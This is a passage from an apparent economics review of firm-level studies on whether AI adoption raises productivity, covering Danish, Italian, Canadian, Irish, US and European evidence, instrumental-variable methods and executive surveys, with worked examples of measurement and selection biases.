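Neither check helps when a firm adopts AI because of what it expects to happen. Suppose a haulage company learns in late 2022 that it has won a large contract for the following year, and buys AI route-planning software to handle it. Its lorries run fuller and output per worker rises by 8%, with the software accounting for 2 percentage points of the rise. Up to 2022 the company's accounts looked like those of its matched counterpart, so difference-in-differences attributes the whole 8% to AI. The method can also understate AI's effect, if managers adopt it to cut costs because they expect a bad year. Rice and Guerrini give unobserved restructuring plans as an example of what their matching cannot rule out.

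Mistakes in recording AI use also distort the results more here than in a comparison at one point in time. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 firms used AI in both 2019 and 2021, and another 30 started in between. If 3% of the remaining 870 firms wrongly tick "yes" in 2021, the 26 false adopters make up 17% of all recorded users that year but 46% of the apparent new adopters. A study of changes relies on the new adopters, and such errors pull its estimate towards zero.

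### Danish and Italian firms gained

Frederic Warzynski's Danish study, summarised in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, combines technology surveys from 2017 to 2021 with company accounts and employee records. Over two years, value added per worker grew 3.7% more at early adopters than at other firms. The share of technical specialists in early adopters' workforces rose by 7.1%.

Warzynski also estimated a production function, which relates value added to capital, technical staff, other staff and AI use. AI adoption was associated with about 3% more value added from the same inputs. When the contribution of each input could vary with AI use, both kinds of labour contributed more at adopters and conventional capital contributed less. This is consistent with AI making workers more productive, but also with adopters having better workers in both groups.

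Comparing growth removes the adopters' initial lead, which existed in Denmark too, but the 3.7% could still include faster growth that would have happened without AI. The survey also defined AI use broadly. Recorded use fell from 36% of firms in 2021 to 15% in 2023, but firms are unlikely to have abandoned AI on that scale, and Statistics Denmark had changed how it framed the question between the two surveys.

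Two Bank of Italy economists, Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), found a larger gain in more recent data. In *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, they linked a 2024 survey of firms with at least 50 employees to company accounts and social security records. They compared the 11% of firms that said AI was important and already in use with the 33% that said it was not important to their business. They left out firms that planned to adopt within two years and firms that did not know.

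| Outcome | Change at adopters relative to non-adopters |
|---|---|
| Value added per employee | +5.2% |
| Operating surplus (EBITDA) per employee | +11.9% |
| Return on assets | +0.5 percentage points |
| Operating surplus as a share of sales | +2.0 percentage points |
| Total employment | No significant change |

The gains in value added and operating surplus are largely the same gain. Operating surplus is roughly value added minus labour costs, so if labour costs are 56% of value added and do not change, a 5.2% rise in value added raises the surplus by 11.8% (5.2 ÷ 0.44). Price rises do not seem to explain the gain, since adopters' selling prices changed no differently from other firms'.

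The survey did not ask when firms adopted AI. Ropele and Tagliabracci treated 2016 to 2022 as the period before adoption and 2023 to 2024 as the period after it, because other evidence shows that AI use in Italy accelerated around then. Firms that had used AI since 2020 therefore count as non-users for three years, which would normally shrink the estimate. The survey question also gave cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI, so some firms counted as adopters may have bought those instead.

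The regression adjusts for shocks to four broad sectors and two regions, but firms within a sector can face very different shocks. Energy prices rose and fell sharply during these years and affected foundries much more than makers of scientific instruments, though both are manufacturers. Knowledge-intensive firms were more likely to use AI, and if they did better in 2023 and 2024 for reasons unrelated to AI, the estimate includes that difference. The researchers tested whether adopters were on a different trend before 2023 and report the result for each outcome.

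Their regression also holds each firm's sales and number of employees constant, so if AI helped a firm sell more with the same staff, the estimate would leave out most of that gain. The 5.2% therefore mainly reflects adopters keeping more value added from each euro of sales, which fits the wider profit margin, and is not the full change in output per worker.

### Canada and Ireland show little lasting gain

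The Dais followed more than 2,000 Canadian firms that answered both the 2019 and 2021 technology surveys. It compared firms that began using AI between the two surveys with firms that used it in neither year, and left out those that already used it in 2019. It measured total factor productivity, which accounts for capital as well as labour. Adopters were 10% to 35% more productive than other firms throughout the period, including before adoption.

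The estimated difference in productivity growth was significantly positive in 2020 (+0.64), then significantly negative in 2021 (−0.51) and 2022 (−0.36). If these are differences in logs, they imply changes of 30% to 90% within a year, far more than AI could plausibly cause. The difference was also significantly positive in 2017 (+0.52), at least two years before any of these firms adopted AI, so the trends were not parallel before adoption. Alternative models showed no significant effect, and The Dais concludes that the evidence is mixed.

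The precision of some estimates is also doubtful. The Dais calculated its margins of error by grouping firms into three size bands, but this method needs many more groups to be reliable, and with so few it often makes chance differences look statistically significant. The number of new adopters must also have been small, since few Canadian firms used AI in 2021. The study is therefore weak evidence against a gain of the size found in Denmark.

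*Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* (Siedschlag and Duran, 2025) combines matching with local projections, using Irish data from 2013 to 2024. It compares the change in productivity among new adopters with the change among firms that had not adopted, first from the year before adoption to one year after it, then to two years after, and so on. These separate comparisons show when a gain begins and whether it lasts.

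On average, the Irish gains were small, took time to appear and then faded. They were larger, immediate and more persistent at firms that used AI in marketing, business administration or IT security, and at firms that used it to automate workflows, such as routine clerical steps, or to help with decisions. AI may be better suited to these uses, but they may also be more common at well-run firms. When many uses are compared, a few will also tend to look effective by chance.

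A gain may fade because competitors caught up. As more Irish firms adopted AI, those without it also became a smaller and less typical comparison group, which could raise or lower later estimates.

### The productivity J-curve

Delayed gains fit the productivity J-curve, in which productivity falls at first and later rises above its starting point. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described this pattern in 2021 for technologies such as electricity and computers, which firms can use well only after reorganising their work.

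Part of the fall may be an accounting effect. Suppose a firm with 100 workers produces £80,000 of value added per worker, and ten of the workers spend a year cleaning data for an AI system. Output falls to £7.2m, or £72,000 per worker. The firm now owns a data set that took work worth £0.8m, but its accounts treat that work as a cost. If the accounts counted the data as £0.8m of output, productivity would not fall. Later the data raise sales, and productivity seems to jump because the accounts never recorded the data as an investment.

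The rest of the fall is a real loss. A factory that lets an algorithm adjust its machines may waste material while the system tries out settings, or keep the old production line running as a backup. A study that stops at this stage will find that AI lowers productivity.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on both parts of the curve. The study, conducted with the US Census Bureau, uses two data sets on manufacturers. One follows about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017 and records their AI use in 2017. The other covers about 28,500 plants in 2021, when roughly 23% of American plants used some form of AI. Both data sets predate generative AI and cover technologies such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots.

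The firm-level analysis compares changes from 2012 to 2017, on the assumption that almost no firms used AI in 2012. A firm that scored one standard deviation higher on the index of AI use had 2.6% lower sales in 2017 than it would otherwise have had. Its value added was 1.9% lower, after allowing for capital and labour. Profits fell by about $4m, against an average of $19.5m, though this estimate is less certain. Few firms used AI in 2017, so a typical adopter probably scored several standard deviations above the rest and may have lost more than these figures suggest.

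In the 2021 plant data, plants with an AI score one standard deviation higher had about 10% more value added before any adjustment, because larger plants use more AI. After adjusting for size, industry, management, age and capital, they had 1.3% less. An instrumental-variable estimate in the same paper puts the loss at 44%, but it applies only to the roughly 3% of plants whose adoption depended on having AI expertise.

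The results based on this instrument also suggest why productivity fell. Plants that used more AI held larger stocks of unfinished goods, had more industrial robots and employed fewer people. Those at least 25 years old also dropped some established management practices, such as making sure workers know the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping these practices accounts for about half of the productivity loss at older plants. The larger stocks and dropped practices are signs of real disruption, so the fall was not only an accounting effect.

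### Later growth, age and survival

McElheran and colleagues then followed the same kind of firm from 2017 to 2021. Firms whose AI use was one standard deviation higher in 2017 had 0.8% more employment growth, 0.5% more sales growth and 0.3% more growth in sales per worker over the four years. If AI caused these differences, the productivity gain would recover less than a fifth of the earlier 1.9% loss, though the two measures differ. The data cover the fall and the start of a recovery, but they do not show productivity rising above its starting point.

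The three growth figures are also hard to reconcile. If employment grew by 0.8% and sales by only 0.5%, sales per worker should have fallen slightly. The contradiction can arise because each regression adjusts for a different starting value, but the 0.3% productivity gain still looks fragile.

Young firms did much better than old ones. The table applies the paper's estimates to firms of different ages, assuming AI use is one standard deviation higher.

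| Age of firm | Value added for given inputs, 2012–17 | Growth in sales per worker, 2017–21 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 13 years | 0% | +0.7% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 40 years | −3.4% | +0.1% |

On these estimates, firms younger than about 13 years had no initial loss. The average firm in the sample was 25 years old, so the average result mostly describes established manufacturers. McElheran and colleagues suggest that older firms lose more because their productivity depends on routines that AI disrupts, while start-ups have fewer such routines. Firms that aimed to enter new markets also had smaller losses, but firms that competed mainly on low costs did not.

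The growth figures include only firms still operating in 2021, so they leave out any that AI had pushed out of business by then. If 20 of 100 adopters lost 20% of their productivity and closed, while the other 80 gained 5%, the figures would show an average gain of 5%, but the average change across all 100 would be zero. McElheran and colleagues say their later estimates are less reliable than those for the initial loss and probably still too high because of selection.

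Rice and Guerrini found a similar pattern among listed companies. They split their results at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The table shows the difference in annual growth between adopters and their matched counterparts over roughly the three years after adoption.

| Annual growth, percentage points | Before the fourth quarter of 2022 | From then to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.8* | +0.7 |
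| Employment | −0.3 | −0.7* |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4* | +1.6 |

The asterisks mark estimates that are significant at the 5% level. The later rise in revenue per employee is not quite significant at that level. A shortfall of 1.4 points a year would leave revenue per employee about 4% lower after three years, while a gain of 1.6 points a year would leave it about 5% higher.

This reversal could reflect better technology or the upward part of the J-curve, and splitting the results by period does not separate the two. The second column includes both companies that adopted after ChatGPT and the later results of earlier adopters. A company that adopted in early 2020, for example, had used AI for nearly three years when the second period began.

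### Higher output per worker without higher output

In the second column of the Rice and Guerrini table, revenue per employee rose, and slower employment growth among adopters accounts for about half of the difference. The change in revenue growth is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, compares Danish firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms that reported no use. It uses monthly payroll records to estimate each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, then measures how far the firm's employment departed from that trend, relative to non-adopters in the same industry.

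Adopters' employment was about 6% below its earlier trend after two years and 11% below it by late 2025. The whole decline came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, whose employment was about 15% below trend, while larger adopters stayed on trend. The smaller firms hired fewer people, especially in the jobs most exposed to AI, but did not lay off more. Across all adopters, employment in the most exposed jobs fell 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other jobs. Wages did not change.

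These figures do not show what happened to output. Suppose a firm would have had 100 workers and £10m of output without AI, but now has 89 workers.

| | Without AI | Same output, fewer workers | Output falls too | More output, same workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | £10.0m | £10.0m | £8.9m | £11.2m |
| Workers | 100 | 89 | 89 | 100 |
| Output per worker | £100,000 | £112,400 | £100,000 | £112,000 |

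A study of labour productivity would report a gain of about 12% in both the second and the last column. The firm produces more in the last column, but in the second it produces the same amount with fewer people, and the economy gains only if the 11 people it did not hire do something useful elsewhere. In the third column the firm has shrunk and its productivity has not changed.

Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall, since a firm may choose AI and a smaller workforce as parts of the same strategy. Their estimates also depend on the trend from 2021 and 2022, a period of unusually strong hiring after the pandemic. If small adopters had been expanding 3 percentage points a year faster than they could sustain, they would have fallen about 9% below trend by late 2025 even without AI. The gap would also have widened steadily, as Bonin and colleagues found. The close match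 before 2023 is only weak evidence against this explanation, because they fitted the trends to those years.

The size of the decline also varies with the method. In June 2026 Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler reported in *Prompting Change* that employment fell about 8% over two years, or about 14% when they reweighted non-adopters to resemble adopters before 2023. When they repeated the September analysis with annual accounts, the margin of error ran from −8% to +5%. Most studies of AI adoption use annual accounts, so they could easily miss an employment change of this size.

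The Italian study found no significant change in total employment, but it excluded firms with fewer than 50 staff, and its payroll records ended in 2023, before most of the Danish decline. White-collar employment rose and blue-collar employment fell at Italian adopters, whereas the Danish decline was sharper among young, university-educated workers. The Italian adopters were probably using more AI in production, while the Danish firms mostly used it to generate text and code.

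### Why the estimates disagree

The table shows what each study measured. McElheran and colleagues' figures are for a one-standard-deviation difference in AI use, while the other studies compare adopters with non-adopters.

| Study | Years covered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warzynski, Denmark | 2017–21 | Growth in value added per worker over two years | +3.7% |
| The Dais, Canada | Adoption in 2020–21 | Total factor productivity | No consistent change |
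| Siedschlag and Duran, Ireland | 2013–24 | Firm productivity | Small, delayed, short-lived gain |
| McElheran and colleagues, US manufacturing | 2012–17 | Value added for given inputs | −1.9% |
| McElheran and colleagues, US manufacturing | 2017–21 | Growth in sales per worker | +0.3% |
| Ropele and Tagliabracci, Italy | 2016–24 | Value added per employee | +5.2% |
| Rice and Guerrini, listed firms | Before late 2022 | Growth in revenue per employee | −1.4 points a year |
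| Rice and Guerrini, listed firms | Late 2022–25 | Growth in revenue per employee | +1.6 points a year |

The estimated effect of AI adoption can change sign depending on which measure of productivity a study uses. Suppose AI lowers a firm's total factor productivity by 2%, and the firm also buys robots that raise its capital per worker by 12%. With a weight on capital of one third, output per worker rises by almost 2% (0.98 × 1.12^(1/3) = 1.018). A study of total factor productivity would find a loss and a study of labour productivity would find a gain, and both would be right. For this reason, the American loss and the Danish gain are not directly comparable, although Warzynski's estimate from a production function, which does allow for capital, was also positive.

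Time since adoption cannot explain the whole disagreement either. Danish firms gained within two years, while American manufacturers were still behind up to five years after adopting. The type of AI is a more likely reason. Machine vision on a production line requires a plant to reorganise physical work, but an office can add a forecasting tool or a chatbot with much less disruption. The Danish survey covered many industries, and the Irish results were strongest for office uses.

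Ropele and Tagliabracci, like Rice and Guerrini, found gains in the years after ChatGPT's launch. Newer tools may be cheaper to adopt and more useful, but these gains rest on only two or three years of data. The two studies also use different comparison groups. One compares Italian adopters with firms that saw no use for AI, and the other compares listed companies with similar ones that had not discussed using it.

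Suitable comparison firms are becoming scarce. Nationalbanken's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) reports that 59% of Danish firms now use AI. Bonin and colleagues think non-adopters were no longer a credible comparison by 2025, so they studied firms that adopted in 2023. Researchers can still compare early adopters with late ones, but this comparison shows only what a firm gained by adopting sooner.

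## Estimates that use outside variation in adoption

Following firms over time removes the effect of their lasting differences, but not of changes that coincide with adoption, such as a new contract or manager. Some researchers therefore look for what economists call an instrument, something outside the firm that leads some firms to adopt AI but is otherwise unrelated to their productivity.

### How an instrument works

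Suppose a government uses a lottery to give 1,000 of 2,000 firms a voucher for AI software. Because the winners are chosen at random, winners and losers would have been equally productive on average without the vouchers.

| | Voucher | No voucher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share using AI | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Average output per worker | £50,200 | £50,000 | £200 |

The vouchers raised average output per worker by £200, but only 10 firms in every 100 adopted AI because of them. If the vouchers did nothing else, those 10 firms account for the whole difference, so they gained £2,000 per worker each, or about 4%. In general,

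effect of AI = change in average productivity caused by the instrument ÷ change in the adoption rate caused by the instrument

Selection does not distort this estimate. It would still be 4% even if, among the firms without vouchers, AI users averaged £60,000 per worker and the rest £47,500, a gap of 26%.

An instrument must change adoption and be related to productivity only through adoption. Researchers can check the first requirement by testing how well the instrument predicts which firms use AI, and they usually want an F-statistic, which measures how clearly it does so, above about 10. The vouchers would fail the second requirement if firms could also spend them on other software, or if officials had given them to promising firms instead of holding a lottery. Researchers can look for signs of such failures but cannot rule them out.

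Small failures of the assumptions can change the estimate a lot because the formula divides by the change in adoption, which is 10 points. If the vouchers also paid for accounting software that raised the winners' average by £100 per worker, the estimate would rise from £2,000 (4%) to £3,000 (6%). Mistakes in recording AI use also inflate the estimate, although they shrink a simple productivity gap between adopters and non-adopters. If a fifth of users wrongly say they don't use AI and a tenth of non-users wrongly say they do, the recorded difference in adoption falls from 10 points to 7, and the estimate rises from £2,000 to about £2,860.

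Chance differences grow in the same way. If log productivity has a standard deviation of 1, the lottery would need about 480,000 firms in each half to reduce the margin of error to 0.4%, the size of the £200 difference. If adjusting for each firm's earlier productivity reduced the standard deviation to 0.2, about 19,000 firms in each half would be enough.

### European firms and their American counterparts

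The 4% gain that Cebr used in its forecast comes from an instrumental-variable study, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026). Aldasoro and colleagues linked company accounts to the European Investment Bank's annual investment survey, which covers about 12,000 firms in the EU and 800 in the United States. The data run from 2019 to 2024 and exclude financial firms.

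Adopters are defined broadly as firms that use big data analytics and AI, so the estimate may partly describe data analytics. Data analytics still had a productivity premium in several OECD countries after researchers controlled for other technologies. By this definition, 45% of firms with more than 250 employees were adopters, compared with 24% of firms with 10 to 49.

The researchers matched each EU firm with American firms of the same sector and size that had similar investment, innovation, external finance and management practices. They used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI as the instrument. If 35% of the American firms resembling a Spanish parts maker use AI, the instrument's value for the Spanish firm is 35%, whether or not it uses AI itself. A talented manager or a local subsidy in Spain cannot change that figure.

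The researchers found that AI adoption raised labour productivity by 4% on average, after controlling for country, sector, year and firms' finances. Employment did not fall, wages were higher at adopting firms, and medium and large firms gained more than small ones. According to heise's *Economically significant*, a news report on the study, the researchers warn that the result may not last.

Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening (more capital per worker). With the textbook weight of one third on capital, a 4% gain would require about 12% more capital per worker. Unchanged employment doesn't establish capital deepening, because output per worker would also rise if firms used the same capital and staff more efficiently.

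Three of the researchers also analysed the survey without an instrument. In *Europe’s position in the global AI landscape* (Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski, 2026), they compared each firm with itself across the years 2019 to 2025 and found that adopting big data analytics and AI was associated with higher total factor productivity. This suggests that firms used capital and staff more efficiently, and did not only have more capital.

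Average growth in total factor productivity was an estimated 0.34 percentage points higher than it would have been without adoption. If that is an annual figure, it adds up to about 2% over six years. Since 46% of EU firms were adopters in 2025, the average adopter would have gained more than 4%. If it covers the whole period, and adoption rose by 20 percentage points, the average adopter would have gained 1.7%.

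Under the first reading, the simple regression estimate is at least as large as the instrumental-variable estimate, as we would expect if productive firms were more likely to adopt AI. Under the second, the instrumental-variable estimate is larger, perhaps because AI use is recorded with error or because the firms whose adoption the instrument affects gain more than most. Either way, the comparison is loose because one estimate is for total factor productivity and the other is for labour productivity.

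### What else American adoption could reflect

The researchers explained their reasoning in a Centre for Economic Policy Research column, which a reader quoted under Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*. They borrowed the idea from Rajan and Zingales, who in 1998 used the characteristics of industries in one country to study growth in others. American firms face different laws, regulations and policies, so the researchers argue that adoption there reflects the technology itself and is plausibly independent of conditions in the EU.

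Using American firms' AI adoption to predict adoption by European firms deals well with reverse causation, because a productive firm in Spain does not cause firms in Ohio to adopt AI. It deals less well with influences that the two economies share. If worldwide demand for chip-making machines rises, American manufacturers may expand and buy AI, while European ones produce more per worker because their factories are running at full capacity. Separate controls for sector and year do not remove the effect of a boom in one sector in particular years.

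The matching creates another difficulty. Suppose two Italian machinery makers are the same size, but one is better managed and develops more new products. The researchers would match it with similarly well-managed and innovative American firms, 45% of which might use AI, compared with 25% of the other firm's matches. The better-managed Italian firm therefore gets a higher value of the instrument, but it would probably be more productive even without AI.

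The researchers report that the matched American and European firms were virtually identical on the characteristics they could observe. This shows that the matching worked, but the more closely the firms match, the more the instrument reflects the European firm's own traits. Controls for country, sector, year and finances account for only some of those traits.

Even a small advantage could explain the result. If adoption is 20 points higher among one Italian firm's American matches than among another's, and this makes the first firm 10 points more likely to use AI, an estimated effect of 4% comes from a productivity difference of 0.4% between the two firms. Better management could produce a difference of that size by itself. The bias could also be negative, since American firms that adopt AI may take customers from their European rivals.

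Other digital investment is another possible explanation. American firms that use AI probably also use more cloud computing, and the European firms that resemble them may too. Revoltella and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation, because other digital technologies were not associated with higher productivity in their regressions.

Bick and colleagues found that productivity grew faster in industries with more AI adoption, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States, but they do not claim that AI was the cause. The similarity suggests that AI has comparable effects in both economies, but the same industries may also be doing well in both for other reasons.

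Researchers can also test an instrument on firms that have not adopted AI. If it affects productivity only through adoption, it should not predict productivity among these firms. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) uses an instrument that combines AI policy with a measure of how ready a field is for AI. Its coefficient on later productivity was 0.038 among companies with AI staff or assets, and −0.004, indistinguishable from zero, among companies with neither. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) applies the same test to an instrument based on the companies from which a firm hires its AI specialists.

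Passing this test is some evidence that the instrument does not affect productivity directly, but it is not conclusive. Firms that have not adopted AI despite a strong push towards it may be weaker than average, which could hide a direct effect.

### Chief executives as an instrument

Kikuchi (2025), in *AI Investment and Firm Productivity*, looked for outside variation in AI adoption by using the chief executive's age, gender, education and experience in technology industries as instruments. Of the 547 Japanese firms studied from 2018 to 2023, 164 had adopted AI. The average age of chief executives was 48 at adopters and 54 at other firms, and 43% of those at adopters had a technical degree, compared with 25% at other firms.

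The estimated gain in total factor productivity was 1.6% with a simple regression and 2.4% with the instruments. Kikuchi suggests that the second estimate is higher because less productive firms are more likely to adopt AI. But the difference is well within the margin of error, and a direct effect of chief executives on productivity would also raise the second estimate.

Chief executives probably also affect productivity directly. A young engineer who takes over a company may buy AI, but may also replace old software, change suppliers and drop unprofitable products. Kikuchi cites earlier research showing that individual chief executives influence investment, financial policy and organisation, and treats it as support for the instruments. But that research also suggests that they affect productivity in ways unrelated to AI. Another problem is that firms choose their chief executives, and a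 company with good prospects in technology may appoint a younger, technically trained one for that reason.

Kikuchi estimates that a chief executive who is ten years younger raises the AI investment measure by 0.15. Multiplying this by the age-based estimate of AI's effect on productivity, 2.4%, gives a gain of 0.36%. If younger chief executives raised productivity by just that much through all their other decisions, the age-based estimate would fall to zero.

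Kikuchi used a Hansen test to check whether the different characteristics gave conflicting estimates, and found no significant conflict (p = 0.29). The test is useful when at least some of the instruments are sound. But youth and technical training could both lead to the same changes besides AI adoption, in which case the estimates would agree but all be too high.

The regression also includes firm and year effects, and every chief executive gets a year older each year. Age can therefore affect the estimate only when a firm replaces its chief executive, and the same is true of gender and education. The estimate depends on firms that changed chief executives during the period, and much else at those firms probably changed at the same time. Kikuchi gives an F-statistic of 26.3 as evidence that the instruments predict AI investment, but it comes from a regression with industry effects instead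 of firm effects, so it does not show that a change of chief executive predicts AI investment.

The 2.4% estimate is also hard to interpret. Kikuchi defines AI investment as the logarithm of spending, which would make 2.4% the gain from multiplying spending by about 2.7. On that definition, a firm that went from spending nothing to spending ¥100m would gain about 12% if the data are in millions of yen. But in the discussion, Kikuchi treats 2.4% as the gain from adopting AI at all. For these reasons, the study is much weaker evidence than the European one.

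### Which firms the estimates describe

In the voucher example, 20% of firms would have used AI anyway, and 70% did not use it even with a voucher. The vouchers changed nothing at these firms, so these firms contribute nothing to the estimate. The £2,000 gain applies only to the remaining 10%, and the data do not show what the other users gained or what the non-users would have gained. Economists call such an estimate a local average treatment effect. It also relies on the assumption that the vouchers did not discourage any firm from using AI.

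Different instruments affect adoption at different firms, so two sound studies can give different answers. The 44% productivity loss that McElheran and colleagues estimated for American manufacturers is an extreme case. They do not think it is representative of digitally advanced businesses that would have adopted AI anyway.

The European estimate gives most weight to firms whose use of AI rises when similar American firms use it more. These probably include many ordinary firms that follow others in their industry. Digital leaders that adopted early and small firms with no use for AI would count for less. Cebr applied the 4% to every firm that will ever adopt AI, which goes well beyond what the instrument can support.

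The typical firm's gain may also be far from the 4% average, even among the firms the estimate covers. If 100 firms adopt because of the instrument, and 60 small ones gain nothing while 40 larger ones gain 10%, the average gain is 4% but the median gain is zero. If the 40 larger firms were already the most productive, the 90th percentile of productivity rises by 10% and the median does not change. If they were the least productive, the 90th percentile does not change. The European study's finding that medium and large firms gained more is consistent with either case, because the study groups firms by size, not productivity.

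Researchers can use an instrument to study the whole distribution of productivity by replacing average productivity in the formula with the share of firms below some level. Suppose 50% of firms without vouchers produce less than £45,000 per worker, compared with 49.6% of firms with them. Dividing this 0.4-point difference by the 10-point change in adoption shows that AI cut the share of the affected firms below £45,000 by 4 percentage points. Repeating this at many levels would show their productivity distributions with and without AI. But reliably measuring a 0.4-point difference would take about 120,000 firms in each group, ten times as many as the EU firms in the European survey.

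## What executives report and what randomised trials find

In the hypothetical lottery for AI vouchers, adoption depended on chance, and real instruments are rarely that close to random. Two other kinds of evidence also avoid comparing adopters with non-adopters. Some researchers ask managers what AI changed at their own firms. Others run randomised trials, usually on workers or customers instead of firms.

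### Executives in four countries

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives between November 2025 and January 2026 through regular business surveys run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. Most respondents were chief executives, finance directors or other senior managers. The American and British surveys are unpaid and staff confirm respondents' identities, which helps to keep out impostors who join paid online surveys. AI use ranged from 59% of firms in Australia to 78% in the United States and averaged 69%.

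Looking back over three years, 89% of the executives reported no effect of AI on sales per employee, and more than 90% reported none on employment. They expected larger effects over the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Around half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people. American executives were the most optimistic, forecasting a productivity gain of 2.25% over the three years, or less than 1% a year.

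The same survey shows why a comparison of adopters and non-adopters could mislead. In the UK, Yotzov and colleagues matched the answers to company accounts and found that firms with higher value added per employee were more likely to use AI, even after controlling for industry, number of employees, average pay and the age of the directors. Adopters would therefore look more productive in a cross-section, even though nine in ten executives say that AI has not changed their firm's productivity.

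Firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were also more likely to use AI. If the executives are right that AI had no effect on productivity, then growing firms were adopting AI, which would bias a difference-in-differences study upwards.

The executives' answers are hard to reconcile with the 4% gain that Aldasoro and colleagues estimated for European adopters. If the 89% includes firms that don't use AI, then at most 11 firms in every 100 noticed an effect, while 69 used AI. For the 69 users to have gained 4% on average, those 11 would need to have gained 25% each, unless many executives failed to notice a gain. The studies cover different countries and define AI differently, but these differences are probably too small to explain the discrepancy.

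### American finance chiefs gave two different answers

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 American financial executives over the same winter. The median firm had 118 employees, and 59% of firms invested in AI in 2025.

The researchers measured AI's effect on productivity in two ways. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue to get the implied change in revenue per worker.

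| Average effect attributed to AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output per worker, asked directly | +1.8% | +3.0% |
| Change implied by revenue and employment | +0.6% | +1.8% |

These averages include firms that invested nothing in AI. Among those that invested in 2025, the implied gain was between 0.8% and 1.5%, depending on the sector.

The median gain in 2025 was zero on both measures, and on the implied measure even the firm at the 75th percentile had no gain. This is consistent with the four-country survey, which asked about sales per employee. Executives report a gain more often when asked about output than when asked about sales.

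Baslandze and colleagues think that the direct answers are higher because revenue takes time to respond and misses some improvements in quality. They note that in each sector the gain reported directly for 2025 is about the same as the implied gain for 2026, which is consistent with a one-year delay. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives, so the match shows only that the executives expect such a delay.

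The survey and the European study also differ on where the gains come from. Aldasoro and colleagues attributed their 4% gain to more capital per worker. Baslandze and colleagues estimate that capital accounts for only about 15% of the implied gain, partly because firms spend much of their AI budget on subscriptions, which they record as running costs.

### British users report gains in productivity but not in revenue

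*AI Adoption Research* (DSIT, 2026) describes a telephone survey carried out for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology between February and May 2025. Interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology at each of 3,500 firms with at least five employees. The weighted share of firms using AI was 16%. The table shows what the 700 firms in the sample that used AI said had happened since they adopted it.

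| Outcome | Increased | No change | Decreased | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' overall productivity | 56% | 35% | 1% | 8% |
| Revenue | 12% | 77% | 1% | 11% |

Earlier in the interview, 75% of the same users had picked "improved productivity of workforce" from a list of possible effects, so at least 10% of users chose it from the list and then, when asked for a percentage, said that productivity had not changed. People are more likely to report a benefit when they are shown it in a list.

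Users reported larger gains than finance chiefs did. Of all users, 24% reported a gain of less than 10%, 16% a gain of 10% to 19%, and 16% a gain of 20% or more. Taking 5%, 15% and 25% as typical values for the three groups, and leaving out the users who didn't know, gives an average of about 8%. American finance chiefs reported a gain of 1.8%. Even if all of it came from the 59% of firms that had invested in AI, those firms would have gained only about 3%.

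One survey put the question to technology managers and the other to finance chiefs. A technology manager may be thinking of the staff who use AI, who made up 30% of the workforce at the average British adopter, while a finance chief is more likely to think of the whole company. The technology manager may also have chosen the software.

A second wave, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), covered 3,503 firms between January and April 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI had doubled to 32%. Half of the users reported a modest rise in productivity. Costs had fallen at 24% of them, risen at 9% and not changed at 64%. Only 14% of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations.

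The share of users reporting higher productivity fell from 56% to 50% while the number of users doubled. If the users from 2025 had answered as before, only 44% of the new ones would have reported a gain. The firms with the most to gain may have adopted first, but the newer users have also had less time to see results. Part of the fall could also be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is around 5 points even before allowing for weighting.

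### Recall, attribution and rounding

Executives' estimates avoid selection because each firm is compared with itself, but the executive has to work out what the firm would have produced without AI. Yotzov and colleagues show that their respondents forecast their own sales and employment well, but estimating what sales would have been without AI is a different skill. Many of the firms DSIT interviewed had no formal way to measure how AI affected revenue or productivity.

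Managers could overstate or understate AI's effect on productivity. A manager who argued for an AI project has a reason to credit it for a good year. But if AI saves each of 200 employees ten minutes a day, the firm's accounts may not show the gain, and a finance director who relies on them would then report no effect.

Recall is especially hard when the question covers three years. In the British part of the four-country survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% the following winter. Many respondents had used AI for only a few months of the period they were asked about, and few would remember their output per worker before adopting it.

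Rounding can hide small gains. In the American survey, the smallest increase a respondent can choose is "1 to 5%", and the option next to it is little or no change. Suppose AI raised a firm's revenue by 0.8% and cut its employment by 0.7%, the changes that executives in the four-country survey expected on average. The finance chief would answer "little to no change" to both questions, so the productivity gain calculated from those answers would be zero. But output per worker would have risen by about 1.5%. Asked about that directly, the same person would choose "1 to 5%", and the researchers would record the midpoint, 3%. The two measures would differ by 3 points even though every answer was accurate.

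The difference between the two measures remained when Baslandze and colleagues used the bottom or top of each range instead of the midpoint. Rounding could still account for some of the difference, because no choice of values can recover the exact figures behind the answers.

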